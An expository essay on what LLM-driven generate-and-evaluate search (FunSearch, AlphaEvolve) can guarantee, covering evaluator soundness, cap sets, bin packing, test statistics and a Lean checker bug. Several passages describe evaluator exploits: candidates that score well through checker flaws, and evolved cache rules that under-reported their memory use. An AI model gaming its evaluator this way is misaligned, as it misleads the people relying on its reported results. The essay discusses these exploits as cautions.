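# What generate-and-evaluate search guarantees about the solutions it finds

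## How the loop works and what a guarantee could cover

In generate-and-evaluate search, one computer program, the *generator*, proposes candidate solutions to a problem, and another, the *evaluator*, scores them. The two run in a loop, and the best candidates so far serve as starting points for new ones. In current systems, the generator is usually a large language model (LLM) that edits computer code. Such searches have found new mathematical objects, faster algorithms, code for graphics processors and quantum programs.

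The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) describes the tasks in this field that way. LLMs make many mistakes, so confidence in a result has to come from the check, and checks differ a great deal. One evaluator may verify an algebraic identity exactly, while another times a program on a few dozen inputs. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) warns that it is too easy to confuse a better benchmark score, a finite object that a computer has checked, and a theorem.

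### The loop

In outline, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
archive = [starting program and its score]
best = none
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents         = sample(archive)               # earlier candidates
    candidate       = generator(problem, parents)   # propose a change
    accepted, score = evaluator(candidate)          # run or inspect it
    add candidate and score to archive
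    if accepted and score beats best:
        best = candidate
return best
```

Real systems implement each line differently. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the common pattern for LLM-driven systems. A database stores every candidate's source code and scores. The system picks one or more parents, and the LLM writes a patch (a set of code edits) that changes one parent or combines several. Usually a fixed, human-written algorithm decides which earlier candidates go into the LLM's prompt. *AgentDiscover* (2026) gives that decision to an LLM agent too.

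OpenEvolve, an open-source engine that resembles Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, is one example of this loop. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used it to search for rules about what a language model should drop from its working memory. OpenEvolve's archive is a grid of cells, each holding the best program so far of one type. The engine samples a parent, builds a prompt from it and a few neighbours, applies the LLM's edit, and runs the new program through a series of tests. The new program replaces the one in a cell only if it passes the tests and beats that program. In one run of 1,500 iterations, about 12% of the LLM's edits got into the archive.

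Often the LLM writes a program that searches for the solution, rather than one that is the solution. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and mostly had the LLM write search routines. The evaluator ran each routine for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scored the best object it found. Checking that object doesn't require understanding the routine, which may be a collection of unexplained tricks.

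The evaluator influences the search mainly by determining which candidates the LLM is shown. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five tasks. When they showed the LLM the best programs without their numerical scores, results barely changed (2.578 against 2.642 on an optimisation task). When they showed it randomly chosen programs with their scores, the result on the same task fell to 1.429. An evaluator error can therefore affect more than one candidate, because a bad candidate with a high score enters the archive and becomes a model for later ones.

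When an evaluator gives partial credit, a good score does not show that a program is correct. For that, somebody has to specify which candidates count as accepted. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends evaluating programs in three stages. The first rejects programs with syntax errors or security problems and gives them a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion. The second runs functional tests and returns the share that the program passed, instead of pass or fail. The third measures speed, memory use or whatever else the user wants to improve. Partial credit is useful for the search because a program that passes 90 tests out of 100 may be one edit away from passing them all.

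### Soundness

An evaluator is *sound* for a property P if it never accepts a candidate that lacks P. So if the loop's evaluator is sound for P, every candidate it accepts has P, however unreliable the generator is.

The loop returns only candidates that the evaluator accepted, and the evaluator accepts only candidates that have P, so every candidate the loop returns has P. This proof holds whether the generator is an LLM, a random-number source or somebody trying to cheat, provided that a candidate cannot tamper with the evaluator while it runs.

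In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a system on this principle. An LLM proposed a schedule, checking programs ("critics") examined it, and the LLM could try up to ten times. On 180 travel-planning requests, GPT-4o got 8.3% right alone and 23.9% right with the critics. The other three quarters of the requests ended without an accepted plan. This success rate is poor, but it doesn't violate soundness, because even an evaluator that rejects every plan is sound.

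The evaluator must never accept a bad candidate, because even a tiny error rate matters when the search tests many candidates. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000, and the generator produces 10,000 bad candidates independently of one another. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. Ten thousand candidates is not many for such a system. Georgiev and colleagues put AlphaEvolve's typical use at thousands of LLM samples, and a single evolved search routine can try millions of objects. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a search that rewards high scores will drift towards bad candidates that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

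### What the guarantee rests on

The argument is short because its premise assumes the difficult parts. The guarantee is meaningful only if P is the property people care about, the evaluator tests for P correctly, and the computer runs the evaluator as written.

Problems often start with the *specification*, the precise statement of what a correct solution must do. *Vulcan* (2025) reports a run in which an LLM wrote fifty rules for managing a cache, the fast storage where a computer keeps data that it expects to need again. The evaluator measured improvements of 3% to 5.1% over the simple rule of discarding the oldest item first. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty rules kept extra data about each stored object and under-reported how much. The rules compiled and ran, and the evaluator had no test for this fault.

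An evaluator designed to check the right property can also check it incorrectly. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments. One source was that the evaluator used a discrete approximation of a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. A candidate that scores well through a flaw like this, without solving the intended problem, is an *evaluator exploit*. Many such exploits are possible when a program only has to pass a set of tests.

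McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that a complete proof of a program's correctness would also have to cover the processor, the operating system and the compiler. Hardly anyone does this. Their alternative is to have the program output a *certificate* with each answer, which is data that lets anyone check the answer without trusting the process that found it. The checker is usually much simpler than the program that produced the answer. A sceptic can write a new checker in another language, run it on another machine, and perhaps even prove it correct. McConnell and colleagues also require that the user be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer correct.

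### Four questions about a result

"Is it correct?" turns out to be several questions, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

1. Is this object valid?
2. Does the method work on all inputs?
3. Is the solution the best possible?
4. Will the search find a solution if one exists?

The loop is strongest on the first kind of claim, that an object with property P exists, because a single example proves it. Such an example is called a *witness*. One run of a sound evaluator is enough to confirm the witness, even if the search that found it was lucky or badly designed.

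The second question has the form "for all X", so an example is not enough. A sorting program that handles a million lists correctly may still fail on the next one. *Fresh tests*, meaning test cases that played no part in the search, can expose a program that works well only on the cases used in the search. Guo and colleagues froze their final programs and ran them on 32 unused inputs per task. Their system still beat all four rivals on average, but it fell behind on one task, a matrix factorisation that had been among its largest gains during the search. Passing fresh tests still doesn't prove that a program works on every input. If there are few enough possible inputs, testing them all amounts to a proof. Otherwise, a proof requires a general argument.

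"Nothing better exists" is a "for all" claim, because it means that every other candidate either breaks the rules or scores no higher. The best candidate in a run is only the best that the run produced, and Guo and colleagues state that their own system's choice is not a global optimum. A valid solution can also fall well short of the best one. In one of Gundawar and colleagues' scheduling tasks, the aim was to meet as many friends as possible in the time available, and the critic checked that each meeting could take place. As they describe it, that check would pass a plan to meet two friends where five were possible, so it guarantees only that the plan is feasible.

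A witness can always refute a false "for all" claim, because one counterexample is enough. Sometimes a witness can also establish a true one, with the help of a mathematical proof. McConnell and colleagues use the example of a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, whose points must be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If such a colouring exists, it is the witness. If none exists, the claim covers every possible colouring, and a graph with 100 points has 2^100 of them. A closed path with an odd number of lines is enough to establish this claim, because colours must alternate along the path and the starting point would need both colours. A computer can check such a path very quickly, but someone first had to prove that the path rules out every colouring. For many problems, nobody knows a witness of this kind.

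The fourth question is about the search rather than what it returns, and soundness has no bearing on it. Gundawar and colleagues say that soundness comes from the critics, while completeness depends on whether the LLM can generate all the candidates that might matter. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) calls for a generator expressive enough to provide guesses for the domain. If the generator never proposes the right sort of candidate, even the best evaluator will only reject candidates until the budget runs out.

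### A worked example

Take the set {0, 1, 4, 6}. Its members differ by every whole number from 1 to 6:

1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1, 6 = 6 − 0.

A sound evaluator for this property needs three lines of code and no rounding:

```
def covers(B, n):
    differences = {abs(a - b) for a in B for b in B}
    return all(d in differences for d in range(1, n + 1))
```

Let Δ(n) be the size of the smallest set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a witness that Δ(6) is at most 4, so 4 is an *upper bound* on Δ(6).

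Three numbers are too few for this task. They form only three pairs, so they give at most three different differences, and the task needs six. Hence Δ(6) is at least 4, which is a *lower bound*. This matches the upper bound, so Δ(6) is exactly 4. An argument like this, which shows that no better solution exists, is an *optimality proof*. Running `covers` could not have ruled out three numbers, because there are infinitely many sets of three whole numbers to test.

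Counting pairs is not always enough to prove a lower bound. Five numbers form ten pairs, so counting does not rule out a set of five that covers 1 to 10. Such a set would have to produce each difference exactly once. With the numbers in order, the four gaps between neighbours must therefore all be different and add up to 10, so they are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Gap 1 cannot sit beside gap 2 (together they make a second 3) or gap 3 (a second 4), so it must sit beside gap 4, and those two together make 5. Gap 2 then cannot sit beside gap 3, which would make a second 5. Gaps 1, 2 and 3 must therefore all sit next to gap 4, which has only two sides. So Δ(10) is at least 6. The same evaluator works for n = 6 and n = 10, but proving the lower bound for n = 10 required this extra argument about gaps.

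The general version is one of the 67 research problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve. As n grows, Δ(n)²/n approaches a constant that nobody has determined. The constant is also the greatest lower bound of these ratios, so any single set gives an upper bound on it. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record, 2.6571, came from a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve failed to beat that on its own. After the researchers showed it code for a known family, the Singer difference sets, it found a set that lowered the bound to 2.6390. The first attempt failed even though a better set existed, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a failed search.

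The lower bound, 2.434, comes from a mathematical argument about all such sets, and AlphaEvolve's new set does not change it. The constant lies between 2.434 and 2.6390.

### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant* is software that lets people or programs write statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core called the *proof checker* does the checking (Lean's documentation calls it the kernel). According to the Lean Language Reference, this core only checks proofs, so bugs in the much larger body of proof-finding tools around it do not threaten soundness. This is an instance of the basic result about the loop, with the proof-finding tools as the generator.

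With a proof assistant, a loop can also settle claims of the form "every X has property P." Such a claim has no witness, but the loop can search for a proof, which is a witness to the claim that a proof exists. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) states the guarantee as probabilities for an LLM that writes proofs in Rocq, another proof assistant. The LLM has some probability between 0 and 1 of finding a proof if a claim is true, and probability 0 of getting a proof past the checker if the claim is false.

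That zero depends on the checker, and Lean's had a flaw in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof was invalid and that Lean accepted it only because of the flaw. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the flaw, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that nanoda, an independently written checker, did not share the flaw. But nanoda had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

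Even with a perfect checker, people would still have to get the specification right. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove.

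## FunSearch: an exactly checked set and a packing rule scored on samples

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, is a generate-and-evaluate system that Google DeepMind published in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, present its results as the first discoveries made with an LLM on established open problems. FunSearch used a small code-writing model and about a million samples per result, and it could change only one short function at a time. Its two best-known results came from the same loop but have very different guarantees. One is a set of 512 vectors that anyone can check exactly, and the other is a rule for packing items into bins, which the researchers scored on sample problems.

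### One function inside a fixed program

A FunSearch user writes a complete program, the *skeleton*, and marks one function in it for the LLM to rewrite. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of that function, the lower-scoring one first, and then the header of a new version for the LLM to complete. The evaluator runs the whole program with the new function in place. It discards versions that crash, run too long or produce invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores.

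For the 512-vector set, the skeleton was a greedy algorithm, which adds one vector at a time and never takes one back. In outline:

```
def solve(n):
    chosen = []
    for v in sorted(all_vectors(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if can_be_added(v, chosen):    # v breaks no rule
            chosen.append(v)
    return chosen
```

The LLM writes only `priority`, which gives each vector a number. A bad `priority` function produces a small set but never an invalid one, because the test in `can_be_added` is part of the skeleton, which the LLM does not write. In the slides *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, gives this guarantee as a reason for the design.

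### The 512-vector cap set

A *cap set* is a set of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors sum to the zero vector. Vectors are added entry by entry modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. In this arithmetic, three different vectors that sum to zero form a line, so a cap set is a set with no complete line.

In dimension 2 there are nine vectors. The set {00, 01, 10, 11} contains four triples, and their sums are:

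00 + 01 + 10 = 11

00 + 01 + 11 = 12

00 + 10 + 11 = 21

01 + 10 + 11 = 22

None of these is 00, so the set is a cap set, which shows that dimension 2 has a cap set of size 4.

No cap set of size 5 exists in dimension 2, but this has to be proved. The nine vectors can be split into three parallel lines. A cap set has at most two vectors on each line, so five vectors would have to split 2, 2 and 1, leaving one vector, x, alone on its line. Three other lines pass through x, and together they cover every vector outside x's own line. The other four members of the set lie on those three lines, so two of them must be on the same line as x, which a cap set doesn't allow.

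Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 of them. FunSearch found one with 512. Any two different vectors a and b lie on exactly one line, whose third vector is −(a + b). A checker therefore only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third vector is not in the set. This takes a fraction of a second and uses only whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that the claim FunSearch proved is equivalent to the statement that some subset of these 6,561 vectors has the required properties.

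The version of the skeleton in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* returns the size of the set without rechecking the finished set. During the search, the guarantee therefore depended on the greedy code being right, but now the set is public and can be checked directly. The researchers read the evolved function and noticed that a vector's priority depended on whether certain pairs of its entries matched. From this they worked out by hand a short description of the set as a union of four groups of 128 vectors, which anyone can use to rebuild it without FunSearch or an LLM.

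Only 4 of the 140 runs found the 512-vector set. This doesn't weaken the result, but it shows that failing to find a larger set is weak evidence that none exists. If each run independently succeeds with probability 4/140, a team that tried ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of missing the set and might have concluded that 496 was the limit.

The true maximum in dimension 8 is still unknown. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Maximum numbers of cards that would have no SET* lists exact values only up to dimension 6, where the maximum is 112. The title refers to the card game SET, in which each card represents a vector with four entries and players look for lines. In slides from 2026, Fawzi still gives 512 as the FunSearch result for dimension 8 and describes the case as open.

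### From a finite set to all large dimensions

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension than about dimension 8 in particular. A single cap set gives a lower bound on that growth, because joining every vector in a cap set A end to end with every vector in a cap set B produces another cap set in a higher dimension. If three of the joined vectors sum to zero, then so do their first parts, which all come from A. Three members of a cap set can only sum to zero if they are all the same vector, so the first parts are identical. The same goes for the second parts, so the three joined vectors are identical.

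A cap set of size s in dimension m gives one of size s^k in dimension km, for every k, so the size grows by a factor of s^(1/m) per dimension. This factor is the set's *rate*, and the *capacity* is the smallest number that no such rate exceeds. The set {00, 01, 10, 11} has a rate of 2, and the best set in dimension 6 has a rate of 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955. FunSearch's set of 512 vectors was a record for dimension 8, but its rate is 512^(1/8), or about 2.1810. This is lower than the rate from dimension 6, so the new set does not directly improve the lower bound on the capacity.

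For the capacity, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for a different finite object, an *admissible set*. This is also a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, but with other rules:

- every vector has the same number of nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions;
- for any three different vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

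Each vector in an admissible set is a recipe for joining vectors from small cap sets. The construction uses three small cap sets, numbered 0, 1 and 2, chosen so that three vectors never sum to zero if they come from sets 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. The recipe 0212 means a vector from set 0, followed by one from set 2, one from set 1 and one from set 2. The construction collects all the long vectors that any of the recipes allows.

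The result is a cap set. Suppose three of the long vectors sum to zero. If they follow three different recipes, the second rule gives a position where their combination cannot sum to zero. If exactly two share a recipe, the first rule gives a position where the shared recipe has a 0 and the other does not, and that combination cannot sum to zero either. So all three follow the same recipe, and the argument about joined cap sets shows that they are the same vector. A computer has to check only the finite admissible set, and the proof then covers infinitely many dimensions.

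FunSearch first found an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, which raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers saw in the code that the function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the entries within a group left it unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which led to a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each and raised the bound to 2.2202. They call this the largest improvement to the bound in 20 years.

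Such a set has about 2 × 10^15 triples, far too many to test one by one. The skeleton instead worked with a compressed list, each member of which expands into as many as 2,187 vectors. The supplement contains a proof that the expanded set is admissible if the compressed list passes a smaller test. The evaluator's soundness therefore depends partly on a theorem proved by humans.

The bound has moved since then:

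| Source of the lower bound | Capacity is at least |
|---|---|
| Best before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch (2023) | 2.2202 |
| X-evolve (2025) | 2.2203 |
| Naslund | 2.22175 |
| Lu (2026) | 2.2292 |

*X-evolve* (2025), another LLM-driven search, found an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors, more than five times as large as FunSearch's, but raised the lower bound on the growth constant by only 0.0001. The larger improvement came from new mathematics. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026), which also reports Naslund's bound, gives a construction that uses pieces containing complete lines, which older constructions forbid. Lu makes the seven-dimensional pieces by deleting one coordinate from the vectors in FunSearch's 512-vector set. A finite enumeration and exact integer comparisons certify the final bound.

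Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved the best upper bound on the capacity, 2.7551, and no search for larger cap sets can lower it. The remaining gap between 2.2292 and this bound is wide. In dimension 100, the higher growth rate gives a number about 1.6 billion times as large as the lower one does.

### The packing rule

*Bin packing* is the task of fitting a list of items into as few bins of a fixed size as possible. FunSearch worked on the online version, in which each item must be placed as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. The usual simple rules are *first fit*, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room.

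Here the skeleton finds all the bins with enough room for the new item, the evolved function scores each one, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. At the end, the evaluator confirms that the packing is valid and counts the bins. As with the cap set check, the result is exact, but only for the lists that have been tried. People want a packing rule for lists that nobody has tried yet, and the evaluator provides no direct information about those.

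In the main benchmark, bins hold 150 units and items measure between 20 and 100. The supplement gives the best rule for this benchmark, which scores a bin only by the space that would be left in it. A remainder of 2 units or less scores 4. The score then falls to 0.9 for a remainder of 8 or 9 and rises slowly to 0.99 for remainders above 21.

Suppose two bins have 60 and 90 units free, and an item of size 50 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 10 units that can't be used because the smallest item measures 20. The evolved rule scores the first bin 0.95 and the second 0.99, so it puts the item in the second bin, leaving 40 units, enough for another item. If the item had measured 58, both rules would have put it in the first bin, wasting only 2 units.

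To find this rule, the researchers generated 20 training lists of 120 items each, with sizes drawn at random from 20 to 100. They chose among the evolved rules with a second group of 20 lists, of 250 items each. Only then did they run the chosen rule on the public OR-Library test lists, which other people had generated in the same way. They repeated the exercise with item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling loads. The scores are the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the best possible packing:

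| Test set | Lists | Items per list | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 20 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 20 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 20 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 5 | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 1 | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

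These results are strong, and on the lists tested they come close to an optimality proof. The rule's packing of the 100,000 items is within 0.03% of a lower bound that applies to every packing of that list, including those made with all the items known in advance.

The results are also averages over random lists, and a rule with a good average can do badly on a particular list. If a list has 100 items that all measure 70, two fit in each bin, so best fit uses 50 bins. The evolved rule puts the first item in an empty bin, which leaves 80 units. Putting the second item in the same bin would leave 10 units and score 0.95, while putting it in an empty bin would leave 80 units and score 0.99. The rule therefore puts the second item and every item after it in a new bin, and uses 100 bins, twice as many as necessary. Every item is of a permitted size, but random sampling would practically never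 produce such a list. For a list of 120 items, the probability that they all measure 70 is about 1 in 10^229.

A *worst-case guarantee* also covers such lists, and it requires a proof. Best fit has a simple one. Best fit opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the bins already in use, so the contents of any two bins would overfill a single bin. At most one bin can therefore be half full or less, which means best fit never uses more than twice the minimum number of bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention that some online rules have much better worst-case performance but often do poorly in practice.

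The evolved rule doesn't meet the condition in this proof, because it sometimes opens a new bin when the item would fit in one already in use, but it is short enough for a similar argument to work. With items from 20 to 100, the rule opens a new bin only if each bin in use is too full for the item or would have between 8 and 21 units left after taking it. The contents of any two bins therefore add up to at least 129 units, so all bins except perhaps one hold at least 64.5. Since a bin holds 150, the rule uses at most 150/64.5, or about 2.33, times the minimum number of bins, plus one. This guarantee is weak compared with the scores in the table, but it holds for every list of such items, which testing could not have established. The best rule for the Weibull lists is much harder to analyse, partly because it subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score.

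Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the rule generalises. It was evolved on lists of 120 items and did even better on lists of 1,000, but the item sizes came from the same distribution. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), in which mathematicians used FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations, reports that programs evolved on a fixed set of instances tend not to generalise well to others. That paper did not test the packing rule, but its experience fits the way the rule works. The thresholds in the OR-Library rule make sense when no item measures less than 20, and would waste space if many items measured 10.

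### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Google later used the same approach on a packing problem in its data centres, where a scheduler called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half of its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) treats assigning jobs as bin packing with two sizes per item, processor time and memory.

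An early version of AlphaEvolve, whose design comes up in the next section, started from the rule that Google was already using and evolved a replacement. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and m the same fraction for memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of free capacity. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule also favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. For example, a machine with c = m = 0.5 scores −3, while one with c = 0.8 and m = 0.2 scores −5.25.

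As in FunSearch, validity doesn't depend on the evolved code. Borg first determines which machines can run the job, and the rule only ranks them, so even a useless rule can't send a job to a machine without room for it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction."

During the search, a simulator scored each candidate rule by replaying historical snapshots of jobs and machines from across Google's data centres. The team then tested the final rule on recent snapshots that the search had not used, and it beat the rule Google was using. Google then deployed the new rule on all its machines and measured that it recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded.

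The last measurement is better evidence than any simulation, because it includes whatever the simulator got wrong, but it covers only particular workloads over a particular period. Nobody has proved that the rule beats the old one on every workload, and the 0.7% could change if Google's mix of jobs does. This hardly matters for Google, which can keep measuring and switch back if the rule does worse. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred the rule to a neural network trained by trial and error partly because engineers can understand and debug it more easily.

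### What passing random tests shows

Tests can support a precise claim about inputs that nobody has tried, as long as the claim is about a failure rate. Suppose that each test draws an input at random and that the program either passes or fails. Let p be the program's failure rate, the probability that it fails on an input drawn in this way. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

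(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

For n = 10,000, the limit is about 0.03%. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

This calculation is for one program, which somebody chose before drawing the tests. Now suppose there is a list of a million programs, also fixed in advance, and that someone runs them all on the same 10,000 tests and picks one that passes everything. Each program with a failure rate above p has a chance of less than (1 − p)^n of a perfect record. The chance that at least one such program has a perfect record is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is below 1,000,000 × (1 − p)^n. With M for the number of programs:

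M × (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20M)/n.

For a million programs and 10,000 tests, the limit is 16.8/10,000, or about 0.17%. That is less than six times the limit for a single program, even though there are a million times as many chances for a bad program to pass by luck, because the limit depends only on the logarithm of the number of programs.

A generate-and-evaluate loop doesn't work from a list fixed in advance. It uses the test scores to decide which programs the LLM sees next, so with different tests it would have written different programs. Counting the million programs that it happened to write is then no longer enough. One safe method is to count every program that the search could have returned under any tests at all. If that means any program of 1,000 bytes, there are 256^1000 of them, a number with 2,409 digits. Its natural logarithm is about 5,545, and the formula gives (5,545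 + 3)/10,000, or about 55%. (The formula simplifies slightly. Solving the equation exactly gives 43%, which is no more useful.)

So even if a program passes all 10,000 tests, this argument cannot rule out that it fails on 40% of all inputs. That does not make such a failure rate likely, because the calculation allows for the worst possible search, such as one that returns a program that memorises the 10,000 test cases and outputs nonsense on everything else. A program of 1,000 bytes has room for a good deal of memorising. Shorter programs have less room, and if the search could return only programs of 200 bytes, the same formula would give about 11%. This is a reason to trust short evolved functions more than long ones with the same test record.

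Testing on new cases brings the limit back down. When 10,000 new cases are drawn after the search stops and the program is frozen, they test a single program chosen in advance, however it was found. If the program passes them all, the 0.03% limit applies.

All three figures hold only if the test inputs are independent random draws from the distribution the program will meet in use, the program behaves the same way in use as in the tests, and the evaluator judges every test correctly. Snapshots of a data centre on neighbouring days, for example, are not independent because they resemble each other, so 10,000 of them give less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. Even when these conditions hold, the program may fail every time on a kind of input that makes up less than 0.03% of the total, just as the packing rule does badly on lists of identical items. Tests that leave out a whole class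 of inputs are a separate problem, which arises with GPU kernels.

The packing rule was tested on far fewer than 10,000 lists. It passes a list if it uses fewer bins than best fit. Even if it passed all 20 lists in an OR-Library set, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 14%. The limit would be 45% for the five lists in Weibull 10k and 95% for the single list in Weibull 100k. These limits are too pessimistic for long random lists, because one set of 10,000 random items is much like another from the same distribution. But this argument depends on facts about the distribution that the test results alone don't provide.

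### Selection bias in the winning score

The winner of a search usually looks better than it is, because the search selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose 1,000 programs each fail on 5% of inputs, and a search runs each one on 100 random tests. Each program has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of passing every test, so about six will do so. The search returns one of these with a score of 100%, but it will still fail on 5% of new inputs. This *selection bias* doesn't require an evaluator exploit, since the evaluator scored every test correctly.

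This problem doesn't affect the cap set result. A set of 512 vectors that passes the check is a cap set even if it was the best result from a million functions, because the check involves no randomness. For the packing rule, Romera-Paredes and colleagues rightly guarded against the problem by choosing among rules with one group of lists and reporting scores on another.

A second kind of selection remains, between whole runs of the search. The headline score on Weibull 10k, 0.32%, belongs to one particular rule. Ten runs of FunSearch on this problem averaged 0.44%, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, so someone who runs it once should expect a score nearer 0.44%. If the test scores had any part in choosing the rule from among the runs, 0.32% also slightly overstates how well that rule performs. Best fit scores 3.90%, a gap far too large for selection to explain, and all ten runs beat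 both of the standard rules.

If a team sees a disappointing score on fresh test cases, adjusts the search and tests the new winner on the same cases, the 0.03% limit no longer applies to a perfect score on them, because those cases have influenced the search. The team then has to draw new cases, which is quick when a program generates the lists and slow when the cases are next month's jobs in a data centre.

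## AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithms: from approximate numbers to an exact identity

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the standard method since 1969. Like the 512-vector cap set, it is a finite object that a computer can check exactly. It is also an algorithm, and the check proves that it works on every input, which no number of tests could do for the packing rule. But the search used approximate numbers, so the evaluator had to turn them into exact ones before it could accept a result.

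### Programs that search

FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file with hundreds of lines in any programming language. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, does better with stronger LLMs. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. FunSearch had to score each candidate within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time per candidate.

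To avoid wasting those hours on broken programs, AlphaEvolve evaluates in stages, and a candidate reaches the harder tests only if it does well on the easier ones. An early stage may reject a program that would have done well later, so the search can miss a solution, but it cannot accept a false one as long as the last stage is sound.

FunSearch's program for cap sets built the set directly, one vector at a time. The longer running time allows AlphaEvolve to take a different approach for many mathematical problems. It evolves search programs that each have a time limit and try to improve the best object found so far. Some of these programs are good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones are good at fine-tuning. Several programs can therefore contribute to the final object in turn, so running the last one from scratch might not reproduce it.

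### One multiplication per term

The entry in row i and column k of a matrix product is the sum of a_ij × b_jk over all j. For 2×2 matrices, this definition takes eight multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough:

```
p1 = a11 (b12 - b22)            c11 = p5 + p4 - p2 + p6
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            c12 = p1 + p2
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            c21 = p3 + p6
p4 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)     c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 - p3
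p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
p7 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
```

For c12, multiplying out the brackets gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The middle terms cancel, leaving a11·b12 + a12·b22, which matches the definition.

The same check can be written as a sum of three-dimensional arrays. The *matrix multiplication tensor* is a three-dimensional array with one cell for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result C. A cell contains 1 if the formula for that entry of C includes the product of those entries of A and B, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, eight of which contain 1.

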